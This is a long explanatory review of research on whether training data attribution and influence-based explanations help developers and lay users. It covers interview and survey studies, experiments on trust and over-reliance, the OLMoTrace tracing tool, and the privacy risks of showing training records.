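In the summer of 2023, Nguyen and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in fields where the EU's AI Act treats some uses as high-risk, such as health care and employment. Six built models and four only used them. None was familiar with training data attribution, so the interviewers had to explain the idea before asking which training examples would be interesting.

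Two of the four users worked with chatbots in human resources, and neither knew what data their chatbot was trained on. One wanted to learn about new subjects from the chatbot but couldn't judge its replies: "I don't know everything regarding this topic." The other said employees often didn't ask the chatbot the right questions, and hoped an explanation could show them how to ask better ones.

A list of influential passages would not obviously help either of them. Someone who can't judge an answer about Warsaw may not see what an article on Polish exports has to do with it. The chatbot users also wanted training examples that would tell them more about the subject of their question. Chang and colleagues' tests suggest that a keyword search would come closer to providing these.

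The third user, a medical doctor, had worked with heatmaps, which highlight the part of an image that mattered most to a prediction. A heatmap might highlight the lower lungs for a prediction of "atelectasis", a partial collapse of the lung, without showing why the model chose that diagnosis over fluid around the lung. To decide how far to trust a prediction, the doctor wanted to see training cases similar to the patient's, but influence scores don't measure similarity.

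The doctor would hardly have had time to look at any explanation. Learning about the training data was "a luxury", and a back-and-forth with the system was "absolutely unrealistic". The lack of time is a serious obstacle for methods such as AIDE, which require the reader to compare several groups of examples.

The six developers spent much of their time on data. Several used standard model designs, so they expected to gain more from better data than from a better model. One said that data is what "drives your model". The developers had dealt with wrong and missing labels, outdated records, and dates that software had mistaken for ordinary numbers. Influence scores suit this work because a developer who finds a faulty record can correct it and retrain the model.

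Even so, the developers used only ready-made explanation tools, such as SHAP, a popular library for feature attribution. One developer doubted that a single training example would be informative in a large dataset and wanted to know about whole collections of data. Another had noticed that training the same model repeatedly on the same data gives different results, which is also a problem for influence scores.

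A developer at a telecommunications company couldn't tell whether a prediction was right without asking colleagues on the business side. Similarly, the developer in the loan example could delete applicant A's record but might need a loan officer to judge whether A was a fair comparison for the woman with the overdrawn account.

Nguyen and colleagues found the participants through their own contacts, and four users are too few to represent everyone who relies on an AI system. One of the four had worked with machine learning for six years and so was not a lay user. The interviewees were reacting to a description of the idea, and people who like an idea may not use the finished tool.

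### Thirty-one developers and a mock debugging tool

The interviews convinced the researchers that developers were the most promising audience. In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues surveyed 31 of them, using the loan mock-up and a similar one for an app that identifies birds. They recruited people through contacts and advertisements on social media. The figures below come from the first version of the paper, which builds on the ten interviews from 2023. A later revision describes interviews with six developers.

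Each participant saw one of the model's errors and the training examples most relevant to it. They could change what "relevant" meant by choosing what to do to an example and how to measure the result. They also chose how many examples to see, from one to ten, and then submitted the settings that best helped them understand the error. The table gives the percentage of participants who chose each option:

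| Setting | Option | Birds | Loans | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the example | Remove it | 33% | 42% | 38% |
| | Give it another label | 30% | 16% | 23% |
| | Multiply its weight by ten | 37% | 42% | 39% |
| Measure of the effect | Loss | 60% | 35% | 48% |
| | Probability of the predicted answer | 10% | 42% | 26% |
| | Probability of the correct answer | 30% | 23% | 26% |
| Number of examples | One or two | 0% | 0% | 0% |
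| | Three to nine | 33% | 39% | 36% |
| | Ten | 67% | 61% | 64% |

No participant wanted just a single example. Participants said a group of examples gave them a better overview and let them check their guess about the error. They also wanted variety, but few enough examples to "keep the analysis manageable". Because ten was the maximum, the survey can't show whether people thought ten was about right or would have preferred many more.

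Nguyen and colleagues conclude that developers need attribution to groups of training examples. They may be right, but developers who want to see more examples don't necessarily want one score for all of them. The difference matters because the separate scores of several examples can add up to far less than their joint effect, as with the near-identical farm loans.

Participants decided what to do with an example based on what they thought had gone wrong. Someone who suspected a wrong label might want to correct it, while someone who thought the training images were too alike wanted to add new ones. An influence ranking can help with the wrong label, but it covers only existing training data, so it can't identify a missing photograph.

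In the influence formula, removing an example and giving it more weight have exactly opposite effects. A tool that used this formula for both settings would show the same ranking with the signs reversed, so developers would have less choice than they appeared to have.

**How to measure the effect.** One participant wrote, "The loss is not very intuitive." For loans, where the model had only two possible answers, participants found probabilities easier to understand. For birds, more of them preferred the loss, one because it "contains information on all classes". But the usual loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, so it contains the same information as that probability.

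For a single error, ranking training examples by their effect on either measure therefore gives the same order, though it may be reversed. When there are only two possible answers, ranking by the effect on the probability of the predicted answer gives that order too. If the mock-up used the usual loss, the three options for loans showed different numbers but put the same examples first. Developers can misread the loss, which is a reason to doubt that a bank's customers would understand a score expressed in it.

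Nguyen and colleagues report no statistically significant preference for any change or measure. In the bird figures, however, 18 of 30 people chose the loss and only three chose the probability of the predicted answer, a split that chance alone would rarely produce. Eleven of the 61 choices were for removal measured by loss, the combination that influence functions usually estimate, and all 11 involved more than one example.

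Some participants tried every setting and submitted the one that improved the model most, so their choices may reflect which change worked best in the mock-up rather than which list they understood. Participants also found the interface unfamiliar. The researchers did not test whether any of the lists led participants to the real cause of an error.

In their written answers, developers described two needs that a list for a single prediction doesn't meet. They wanted to know whether fixing one error would change the model's behaviour elsewhere, and they wanted to examine similar errors together, because one mistake may be a sign of a wider problem.

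### Why organisations rarely used influential examples

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) is older but reports the largest set of interviews, with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. About 20 of them were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so described how their organisations had used such tools. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so they were probably more interested in explanations than a typical company.

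More than half of the organisations favoured influence functions for finding influential training examples, but only one had deployed them, an insurer that used a model to assess drivers' risk. It hoped to show customers which past drivers had most affected their premium, and so how it priced people like them.

The insurer found the calculation too slow to give customers an answer in a reasonable time. The results were also poor, because the same unusual drivers appeared as influential for every customer, although they resembled none of them. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that influence functions may be more useful for finding outliers than for explaining decisions to the public.

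Developers can now partly fix both problems. Compressed gradients make the calculation much faster, and RelatIF removes many outliers from the lists. But the insurer wanted to show customers similar drivers, much as the doctor wanted to see similar patients. A similarity search would have done that more directly, though it wouldn't have shown which drivers had affected the premium.

Explanations of every kind mostly stayed inside the organisations, where engineers used them to check their models. One company that explained credit models gave feature attributions to the people who made lending decisions, but had not yet shown them to applicants as reasons for a decision. The demand for explanations among these organisations therefore came largely from people who could change a model or overrule it.

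Organisations also tended to treat domain experts' judgement as the standard for a good explanation, and some had an expert check each explanation before users saw it. This can catch nonsense, but the expert may also reject accurate examples that look odd, such as the dogs that helped Koh and Liang's network recognise a fish. Users would then see only examples that matched the expert's expectations.

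The interviews were done before most of the faster methods and today's chatbots existed, so they can't show how many companies use influential examples now. They do show that speed was not the only obstacle.

### Descriptions of a whole dataset

Non-experts had few difficulties with a simpler kind of information. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) showed 27 people plain descriptions of the training data for four imaginary systems, which recommended bail decisions, recognised facial expressions, assessed university applicants and identified speakers. Questions and answers explained how the dataset's makers had collected it, whom it covered, what it was suitable for and what problems it had. Bar charts showed, for instance, how many of the people in the dataset were women.

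Nine participants counted as experts because they had some experience of machine learning, such as a university course. Eight others had a background in computing or engineering, and ten had neither. Four of the nine experts thought the descriptions would be more useful to people with similar knowledge. One expected that the idea of training data would "go over their head" for other users.

None of the 18 non-experts raised this concern. Everyone called the descriptions easy to understand except one participant whose first language wasn't English. In an earlier study by Anik and Bunt with 17 people, an expert also worried that listing a dataset's problems would lead people to complain whether or not the system was fair. If developers share these views, they may withhold information that the public could use.

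The researchers did not test what participants understood, and the participants' confidence is weaker evidence than such a test, though it still has some value. Twelve people with different levels of expertise said the demographic charts helped them see possible biases, and trust ratings were lower when a description revealed problems. But the systems were imaginary, so nobody had a loan or a university place at stake.

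These results don't apply to influence scores. A description of a dataset is the same for every decision, and a reader can understand "most of the applicants came from Canada" without knowing how the model works. To interpret an influence score correctly, that reader has to imagine a model trained without one record, know which answer was the target, and remember what a negative number means.

The simpler description also explains less. One Indian expert imagined being rejected by a university and then learning that only 1% of the training data came from Indian applicants. Such an applicant could reasonably suspect that the model had too little data about people from India, but the description doesn't show whether this affected the decision. An influence-based explanation addresses the individual decision, which is partly why it is hard to read.

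Six participants said the descriptions were not enough to judge whether a system was fair. Three of them, all experts, wanted to know which factors the decision was based on. In a shorter paper on the same study, Anik and Bunt suggest combining information about the data with an explanation of how the model decides. A developer in the 2023 interviews also proposed combining training data attribution with feature attribution.

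### What a larger survey adds

A more recent survey includes many more people without technical training. For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), Smith, Chopra and colleagues surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on AI policy between October 2025 and April 2026. Of these 400 people, 274 said they had little expertise in coding and AI. The researchers recruited most of the users and builders through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

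Participants rated the importance of 13 kinds of information about an AI system and said whether a tool they used provided each one. Information about training data had one of the largest gaps between importance and availability in all three groups, which is good evidence that interest in training data extends beyond developers. However, the availability figures exclude 112 participants who could not say whether their tool provided such information.

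Smith and colleagues then described particular situations and asked people to pick the three kinds of information they would find most useful. For an everyday question to a chatbot, all three groups most often chose sources, a plain explanation and an indication of the system's confidence. Among users, 72% chose sources. One participant in a follow-up discussion wanted them in order to "make sure that the information is accurate".

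The passages that most influence a chatbot's answer often don't support it, so listing them under the heading "sources" would mislead people into using them to check the answer.

Users' priorities also changed with the situation. When the question was about health, 44% of users chose information about what the system should not be used for, compared with 12% for the everyday question. Users' largest unmet need was to know how confident the system was. That fits the 2023 interviews, in which the chatbot user and the doctor wanted help deciding when to rely on a prediction. An influence score doesn't measure confidence, and a list of training examples can look just as convincing whether the answer is right or wrong.

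Only 28% of users said that current practice met their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders. Part of the difference may be that builders are more likely to know where to look for information. About three quarters of builders but less than a third of users knew about model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's data, limits and test results. Influence scores published in a technical format would probably reach the same specialists.

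Nobody in the survey evaluated an influence-based explanation. A person who rates "training data information" as important may want a ranked list, a description like Anik and Bunt's, or just an assurance about privacy. In *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026), for example, five of the 21 participants wanted to know what data AI tools store, train on or infer, and a few wondered whether their inputs might later appear in answers to other people. Influence scores can't show whether a developer used someone's conversation for training, because a conversation can be in the training data and still have almost no effect on a given answer.

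## Experiments with users: trust, understanding and error detection

People may like an explanation, trust the model more because of it, and still be wrong about what the model does. Experiments can measure liking, trust and understanding separately, but few of the experiments that showed people training examples chose them by influence. Most chose examples that resemble the case being predicted, so their results concern how people react to examples in general.

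### Liking, trust and understanding

Researchers measure how much people like an explanation by asking them whether it was clear or helpful. They measure trust with ratings or by counting how often people follow the model's advice, which they call reliance. To measure understanding, they need a task with a right answer, such as predicting the model's next output or finding a fault in its training data.

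Relying more on an AI's advice is an improvement only when the advice is right. Studies of trust calibration, or appropriate reliance, therefore compare how often people follow right and wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how experiments measure trust, lists separate measures for over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice).

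Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications with a model that is right about 80 of them. These invented figures show her decisions with and without a list of training examples:

| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model when it is right (80 cases) | 64 | 72 |
| Follows the model when it is wrong (20 cases) | 10 | 18 |
| Correct decisions in total | 74 | 74 |

With the examples, she follows the model in 90 cases instead of 74. She rejects fewer of its correct predictions (under-reliance falls from 20% to 10%) but accepts more of its wrong ones (over-reliance rises from 50% to 90%). She makes just as many mistakes as before, but a researcher who asked only about trust would probably conclude that the examples helped.

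*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar result when it tested explanations written by a language model, rather than training examples. People followed the AI's predictions more often when a neutrally worded explanation came with them, but their decisions did not become significantly more or less accurate.

*Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a method that explains large forecasting errors by pointing to unusual input values. The explanations helped users understand the errors but didn't affect how much they trusted the model or whether they supported its use.

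### Influential examples and trust in a prediction

Zhou, Hu and colleagues, in *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking*, tested whether seeing influential training examples makes people trust a prediction more. Their 22 participants, mainly researchers and students, acted as managers at a water company. In each task, they learned that a model predicted a certain pipe would fail in the next year and decided whether to replace it.

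The researchers trained two neural networks on the records of about 9,000 real pipes, one 90% accurate and the other 55%. Before each decision, they told participants the model's accuracy. They used influence functions to rank the training pipes, and showed the ten highest-ranked, the ten lowest-ranked, both groups or neither. Each participant saw all eight combinations of model and display twice.

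The display was a chart with a vertical axis for each fact about a pipe, such as its age, length and number of past failures. Each pipe was drawn as a line across the axes. Thicker lines showed more influential pipes and a red line showed the pipe in question, so participants could see at a glance whether the influential pipes resembled it.

After each decision, participants rated their trust in the prediction from 1 to 9. With the 90% model, trust was significantly higher when they saw the top ten pipes, alone or with the bottom ten, than when they saw none. It was also higher with the top ten than with the bottom ten. With the 55% model, the display made no significant difference. *Effects of influence on user trust in predictive decision making* (2019), another paper on the experiment, reports the same result.

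The size of the effect is hard to judge because the researchers rescaled each person's ratings before comparing them:

$$T_{\text{new}}=\frac{T-T_{\min}}{T_{\max}-T_{\min}}$$

Here $T$ is a rating, and $T_{\min}$ and $T_{\max}$ are that person's lowest and highest ratings. Someone who answered only 6 or 7 would get values of 0 and 1, the same as someone who answered only 1 or 9. A clear difference on the new scale could therefore be a small one on the original.

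Zhou and colleagues also did not check whether participants trusted correct predictions more than wrong ones. A model with 90% accuracy is wrong one time in ten, and the influential pipes may have raised trust in those wrong predictions too. Participants trusted the 90% model more than the 55% model even when they saw no training pipes, so the stated accuracy alone could explain the difference. The lack of an effect for the weaker model might mean that people sensibly ignored its examples, or that 22 participants were too few to detect a smaller effect.

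The paper treats the top-ranked pipes as the most similar to the pipe in question and the bottom-ranked ones as the least similar. It suggests that people trusted the prediction more because they could justify their decision with similar cases. But rankings by influence and by similarity often differ, and no participant saw pipes chosen by similarity alone, which might have raised trust just as much. The paper also doesn't explain whether the bottom ten had scores near zero, meaning they hardly affected the prediction, or strongly negative scores, meaning they counted against it.

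The researchers also recorded skin conductance and pulse, hoping to detect trust without asking about it. With the 90% model, some signals were lower when people saw both groups of pipes than when they saw none. But no signal differed significantly between the two models, although the trust ratings clearly did, so the signals are doubtful measures of trust.

### Finding and correcting faults with influential examples

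A more demanding test is whether people can learn something true about a model from its influential examples. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) planted false clues in film reviews and trained a model to classify the reviews as positive or negative. One method was to add one of six neutral adjectives to positive training reviews, so that the model could learn to look for these adjectives instead of the reviewer's opinion. Other clues used first names or pronouns. In the test reviews, the clues no longer indicated the right label.

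Nine graduate students who worked on language processing and machine learning tried to identify the clues. They each completed three tasks, which used different kinds of explanation and different kinds of clue. In every task, they saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified, and they could check their guesses by typing new text into the model. RelatIF, the method that reduces the effect of outliers, selected the influential reviews.

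| Explanation | Clues identified | Average number of inputs tried | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 minutes |
| Highlighted words in the misclassified review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 minutes |
| Influential training reviews with highlighted words | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 minutes |

The students found almost nothing when they had only influential reviews, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues report that most gave up early. The students had to read whole reviews and guess which word mattered. Highlighting the important words made the same kind of list the most useful of the three explanations.

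The figures are imprecise because only nine people took part, and the random pairing of explanations with clues may have made some tasks harder than others. But the gap is large, and these students knew far more about such models than a lay user would. If they could not tell what the influential reviews had in common, someone refused a loan is unlikely to do better with a list of past borrowers.

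The researchers had mixed success when they used influential examples themselves. In a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech, they read the training tweets that had influenced the model's misclassifications and noticed nothing wrong. Methods that highlight words then picked out ordinary words and punctuation, such as "white" and "!". Hiding "white" changed the model's answer for 33.3% of the tweets that contained it, compared with 1.8% for hiding a random word.

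A list of influential examples did reveal a fault in a model that answered yes-or-no questions. When a question had the form "Is X the same as Y?", the top training examples tended to have that form too. The researchers changed such questions to "Is X different from Y?", which should have reversed every answer, but only 23% of the answers changed. A repeated sentence pattern in a list is easier to notice than a single word in a long review.

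People can also use influential examples to correct a model. In *HILDIF*, Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) tried to correct BERT's tendency to predict that one sentence follows from another if they share enough words. They picked five sentence pairs with this kind of misleading pattern and found the 10 or 20 most influential training examples for each. A person rated each example's similarity to its pair from 1 to 5, where "similar" meant that both contained the same misleading pattern. The program then made ten reworded copies of the example for every point in its rating and trained the model further on them.

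The table gives the model's accuracy on pairs with overlapping words, using 20 influential examples for each of the five pairs. Without human ratings, every example received a 5.

| Model | Second sentence follows | Second sentence does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Further training without human ratings | 99.3% | 3.8% |
| Further training with human ratings | 92.7% | 20.8% |

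The ratings clearly helped, although the model still did much worse than guessing on the harder pairs. When the researchers started from five random pairs instead, the ratings hardly helped.

A single expert did the rating, and the researchers already knew which fault they wanted to correct. The expert picked out the relevant examples from an influence ranking that mixed them with irrelevant ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can improve a list of influential examples than that they can learn from one. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), an overview of this kind of system, also describes CINCER, which looks for wrong labels. When the model flags the label of a new example as possibly wrong, CINCER shows a person the training examples that most support flagging it, and the person can correct the new label, the training labels or both.

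Few participants in these influence experiments were close to lay users. Nematov and colleagues tested AIDE, a method that combines influence with similarity, with 33 volunteers, including five beginners. All five agreed that the explanation of a wrong prediction helped them understand it, compared with only seven of the 12 people with intermediate knowledge. The beginners may have understood it better or been less aware of what they had missed.

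### Similar examples and the model's mistakes

The larger experiments chose examples by similarity or simply showed typical members of a class. They include many more people from outside machine learning.

Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, recruited 165 people for one experiment and 184 for another through the website Prolific. Participants saw handwritten digits and the label a neural network had given each one. Half also saw three training images that the network treated as most similar to the digit, and the other half saw three unrelated digits. In one case, the network had read a 6 as a 0, and the explanation showed training images of 0s that looked like 6s.

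Participants rated how far they agreed that each classification was correct, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement:

| Classification | Experiment | With similar examples | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | First | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| Wrong | Second | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| Right | First | 4.73 | 4.67 |

In both experiments, people rated wrong classifications as more correct when they saw the examples, but their ratings of right classifications did not reliably change. The effect was small, and most people still recognised the mistakes. Some may have given a higher rating to say that the mistake was understandable, which would be a fair conclusion after seeing 0s that look like 6s.

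The examples did not affect overall trust in the network, which depended on how often it was wrong. In the second experiment, people who saw errors in 4% of cases reported more confidence in the system than those who saw errors in 12% to 28%. Almost everyone can read digits, so participants could judge the network's performance for themselves. In the water-pipe experiment, where participants could not see whether a pipe would fail, the examples did raise trust. Ford and colleagues suggest further tests on subjects that users know less about. Loan decisions would be one such subject, because an applicant can't easily tell whether the model has misjudged the risk.

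Examples can also improve people's opinion of a system just after it has failed. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a program tries to recognise what people draw. Some users saw typical drawings of the thing they had meant to draw, such as avocado drawings from the program's training data (an example illustrated in Microsoft's *Image recognition*). When the program failed to recognise a drawing, people who saw such examples felt they understood the program better and rated it as more capable.

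Other users saw comparisons with similar drawings of different things. These did not always improve users' opinions of the program, possibly because they exposed its limits. If so, the less popular explanation may have given people a more accurate idea of what the program could do. But the reported results concern users' impressions, so they don't show which group could better predict the program's mistakes.

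*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, a 2018 study by Binns and colleagues that also used the most similar training case as an explanation, examined whether people thought automated decisions were just. Across three experiments, the style of explanation mattered mainly when participants could compare several styles, which a customer who receives only one explanation from a bank can't do.

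### Better ratings without better judgement

A 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues directly tested how well people understood a system when its advice was explained with past examples or explicit rules. Rules helped people identify which factor had decided the advice, but neither rules nor examples enabled them to predict what the system would do, according to *Evaluating XAI A comparison of rule based and example based explanations*, a set of notes on the experiment.

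An example-based explanation refers to past situations in which the advice turned out to be true or false. This gives people a reason to accept the advice, whereas a rule gives them little reason to think the advice is right. Examples can therefore be more convincing than a rule but reveal less about how the system works.

*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) tested a model that explains its output with prototypes (typical examples) and named attributes. Participants were fairly confident in correct outputs with or without an explanation. But as the model gave more explanation, they tended to become more confident in wrong outputs and more willing to accept them. Even a true explanation can have this effect, because a real training case can still support a wrong diagnosis.

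People who know less about a task may be more likely to follow wrong AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited through Prolific on decisions about teaching. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the Prolific group followed it more often overall. Adding the AI's reasons as text increased over-reliance, while highlighting parts of the material had no notable effect. The experiment did not use training examples as explanations, but it shows that results from professionals may be too optimistic for lay users and that the form of an explanation matters.

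Examples do sometimes improve judgement. Ford and colleagues describe experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people used an AI to help them judge whether meals were high in fat. They performed better when they saw photographs of similar dishes. People can use the information in a photograph of food directly, so the examples may have helped them judge the meal without teaching them anything about the model.

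Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, studied trust calibration. They showed examples to 33 people using a program that identified leaves correctly 71% of the time. The examples appeared as photographs or as charts of their features, in three layouts. Some of these displays improved appropriate trust, so whether the same examples help may depend on how they are presented.

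These successes are evidence that examples don't always mislead. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) likewise describes the results of earlier experiments with explanations as mixed. These mixed results are a reason to measure participants' judgement directly, because their approval of a display doesn't show whether it helped them.

### Whether people notice a wrong explanation

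In all these experiments, the explanations might also have been inaccurate. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied the accuracy of explanations in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, using heatmaps, a form of feature attribution, instead of training examples. All 200 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, but 134 reported no technical background.

Participants saw wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. Random peaks and valleys elsewhere made this stretch hard to find, so a heatmap highlighted it. For some participants, the researchers shifted the heatmap so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered the right stretch. Everyone practised on 20 lines, seeing the AI's answer after each guess, then predicted its answer for 20 more without feedback.

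| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy in predicting the AI | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Random guessing would give 50%. The difference between the top two groups was inconclusive, but people with 70% or 55% correct heatmaps did clearly worse than those with fully correct ones. Yet 40% and 37% of these groups, respectively, agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of the group with fully correct heatmaps. The lower ratings suggest that some people sensed a problem, but many did not, even though the practice round had repeatedly shown them when their guesses were wrong.

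Correct explanations did not guarantee understanding either. Of the 51 people shown fully correct heatmaps, only 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the pattern. Across all groups, 23 people wrote only about the heatmap and not about the line beneath it.

With correct heatmaps, participants who said they understood tended to predict somewhat better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43 for the five statements they rated. With less accurate heatmaps, this relationship mostly disappeared, so people's own ratings were least informative when a designer would most need them. Baer and colleagues caution that other kinds of explanation may behave differently. Their experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether the bad heatmaps misled people or merely failed to help them.

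A wrong list of influential examples would probably be at least as hard to detect. Users can inspect the part of the input that a heatmap highlights, but an influence score estimates what would have happened in a training run that never took place. Participants in this experiment could also compare their guesses with the AI's answers 20 times, whereas someone refused a loan sees one list for one decision and has no answers to compare it with.

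## Tools in use and the limits on showing training data to the public

At least one public tool links a chatbot's answers to its training data, though it matches text instead of measuring influence. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation, offers OLMoTrace on its website for OLMo, a family of language models whose training data is public. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe the tool as the first to trace outputs to a full training set of trillions of tokens in real time.

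### How OLMoTrace finds a match

One of the OLMo models was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Reading all of that for every answer would take far too long, so Ai2 indexed it in advance. The index, called a suffix array, lists every position in the training text, ordered by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary orders words. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, and a program can find them by repeatedly halving the section of the list it searches, which takes about 43 halvings for 4.6 trillion positions.

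For each token of the answer, the program searches for the passage that runs from that token to the end of the answer. The training data rarely contain such a long passage word for word, so the search usually ends at the place in the list where the passage would be. One of the two entries next to that place shares the longest opening with the passage, and this opening is the longest exact match starting at that token. The searches run in parallel, and the program then discards any match that lies inside a longer one.

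Many of the remaining matches are stock phrases. To find the distinctive ones, OLMoTrace looks up how often each token $t_i$ in a match occurs in the training data and multiplies these frequencies:

$$P(\text{match})=\prod_i p(t_i)$$

The program keeps the matches with the lowest values, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. Suppose one matching phrase has six common tokens that each make up 1% of the training text, and another has five rare tokens that each make up 0.01%. Multiplying these shares gives values of $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-20}$, so the program ranks the shorter phrase first. When Liu and colleagues kept the longest matches instead, the documents were less relevant.

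For each match, the program retrieves up to ten documents, chosen at random if there are more. It then ranks all the retrieved documents by keyword search (BM25), with the user's question and the model's answer as the search terms. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the matches and retrieving the documents averaged 4.46 seconds per answer on a computer without GPUs, whereas scoring a training set of this kind by influence could cost hundreds of dollars per query.

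### What the user sees

OLMoTrace highlights the matching phrases in the answer and lists the documents beside it, with stronger colours marking the more relevant ones. Clicking a phrase shows the documents that contain it, and selecting a document shows which phrases it shares with the answer. Each document appears as an excerpt of about 80 tokens, which the user can expand to 500. For most documents from the web, the user can also find the address of the original page.

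To check the ranking, one human expert rated the top five documents for each of the 98 conversations on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers then had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rate the same documents. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with the expert's, so the researchers used GPT-4o to adjust the settings.

| Version of OLMoTrace | Rated by | First document | Average of the top five |
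|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier settings | Human expert | 1.90 | 1.43 |
| Earlier settings | GPT-4o | 1.73 | 1.28 |
| Final settings | GPT-4o | 1.82 | 1.50 |

The last row may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-4o both guided the adjustments and judged the result. The ratings measure only whether a document is on the same topic as the conversation. Liu and colleagues illustrate possible uses with case studies, but these don't test what ordinary users conclude from the highlights.

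### An exact match is not a cause

Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting the documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it. But they also present the tool as a way to explore where a model may have learned a phrase, assuming that documents with the same wording are likely to be influential. A user who sees a highlighted phrase next to a document containing it could easily make the same assumption without having read the warning.

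One of their case studies shows the difficulty. OLMo correctly solved a problem from an American mathematics competition, and its solution included this line:

$$\binom{10}{4}=\frac{10!}{4!\,(10-4)!}=210$$

OLMoTrace found the same line in the data from the last stage of training. Anyone can see the match, but a model that had learned the general formula would probably write the same line without having seen it, because the notation is standard and 210 is the only correct result. Deleting the document might therefore not change the answer. The model could have learned the formula from an exercise about choosing three people from a group of eight, which OLMoTrace would not find if the exercise shared no distinctive phrase with the answer. Ruis and colleagues found influential passages of this kind for questions about slopes.

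Exact matches are more useful for checking facts. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, OLMoTrace found pages with the same words. A user could open one, read the context and decide whether to trust the website. But a widespread false claim would also have many matches, so a highlight alone isn't evidence that a statement is true.

### Summaries in plain language

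An influence-based tool could make its lists easier to read by grouping similar examples and describing each group in a sentence. The refused loan applicant might read that "earlier applicants with overdrawn accounts" had affected the decision, without having to interpret five records and their scores. *Concept Influence* did the grouping step for its own analysis, sorting training examples by topic.

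Such a summary could still mislead her. The tool would have to estimate each group's effect directly, because adding up the scores of single examples doesn't reliably give that effect. The summary could also give a reason that the calculation didn't establish. If the refused applicants had both overdrawn accounts and long loans, a language model writing the summary might mention only the accounts, even if loan length had mattered more.

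In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) leave open whether non-experts could use influence scores effectively, since influential texts may seem unrelated to the output. They sketch an interface for crediting writers, but it relies on similarity and they did not test it with users.

### Training data that nobody outside can see

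OLMoTrace could work for any model, but the company running the tool needs the model's full training data, which only the developer has for most leading chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose, and training data was among the topics they disclosed least about. The companies' average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had also changed the criteria and some of the companies they scored.

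Companies that let people download a model's parameters don't necessarily disclose what they trained it on. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release parameters, but their average transparency score was only 30. Outside researchers can run such a model but can't search its training data.

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright lawsuits have also encouraged AI companies to say little about their data. A tool that displayed a protected work beside an answer could give the copyright holder evidence for a claim. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace makes copyrighted, personal and toxic material in the training data easier to find.

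If a developer with closed data published influence-based explanations, users would have to trust them, because nobody outside the company could repeat the calculation or check whether the company had left out an embarrassing source.

### Exposing the people in the records

Publishing the data can also expose private information when the records describe people. If the bank shows applicant A's loan, account status and refusal to the woman it refused, it discloses another customer's finances. Removing A's name may not be enough, because someone who already knows some of these details could recognise the record and learn that A had applied.

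Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Explaining Machine Learning Models*, measured how often influence-based explanations reveal that a particular record was in the training data. They used Koh and Liang's method on samples of 4,000 hospital records and on the photographs of dogs and fish. When someone requests an explanation for a case that was itself in the training data, that case often appears in its own list of influential examples. The table shows how often this happened, depending on how many examples the explanation contained:

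| Training records | One example | Five examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospital patients | 34% | 64% | 77% |
| Patients aged 0 to 10 | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| African American patients | 38% | 68% | 81% |
| All dog and fish photographs | 26% | 36% | 39% |
| Photographs with birds | 64% | 85% | 90% |

The photographs in the table come from a test with a neural network. With a different type of classifier, about 90% of the photographs were the most influential example for their own prediction. All the patients in the hospital data had diabetes, so confirming that a person's record is in the data also reveals that the person had diabetes.

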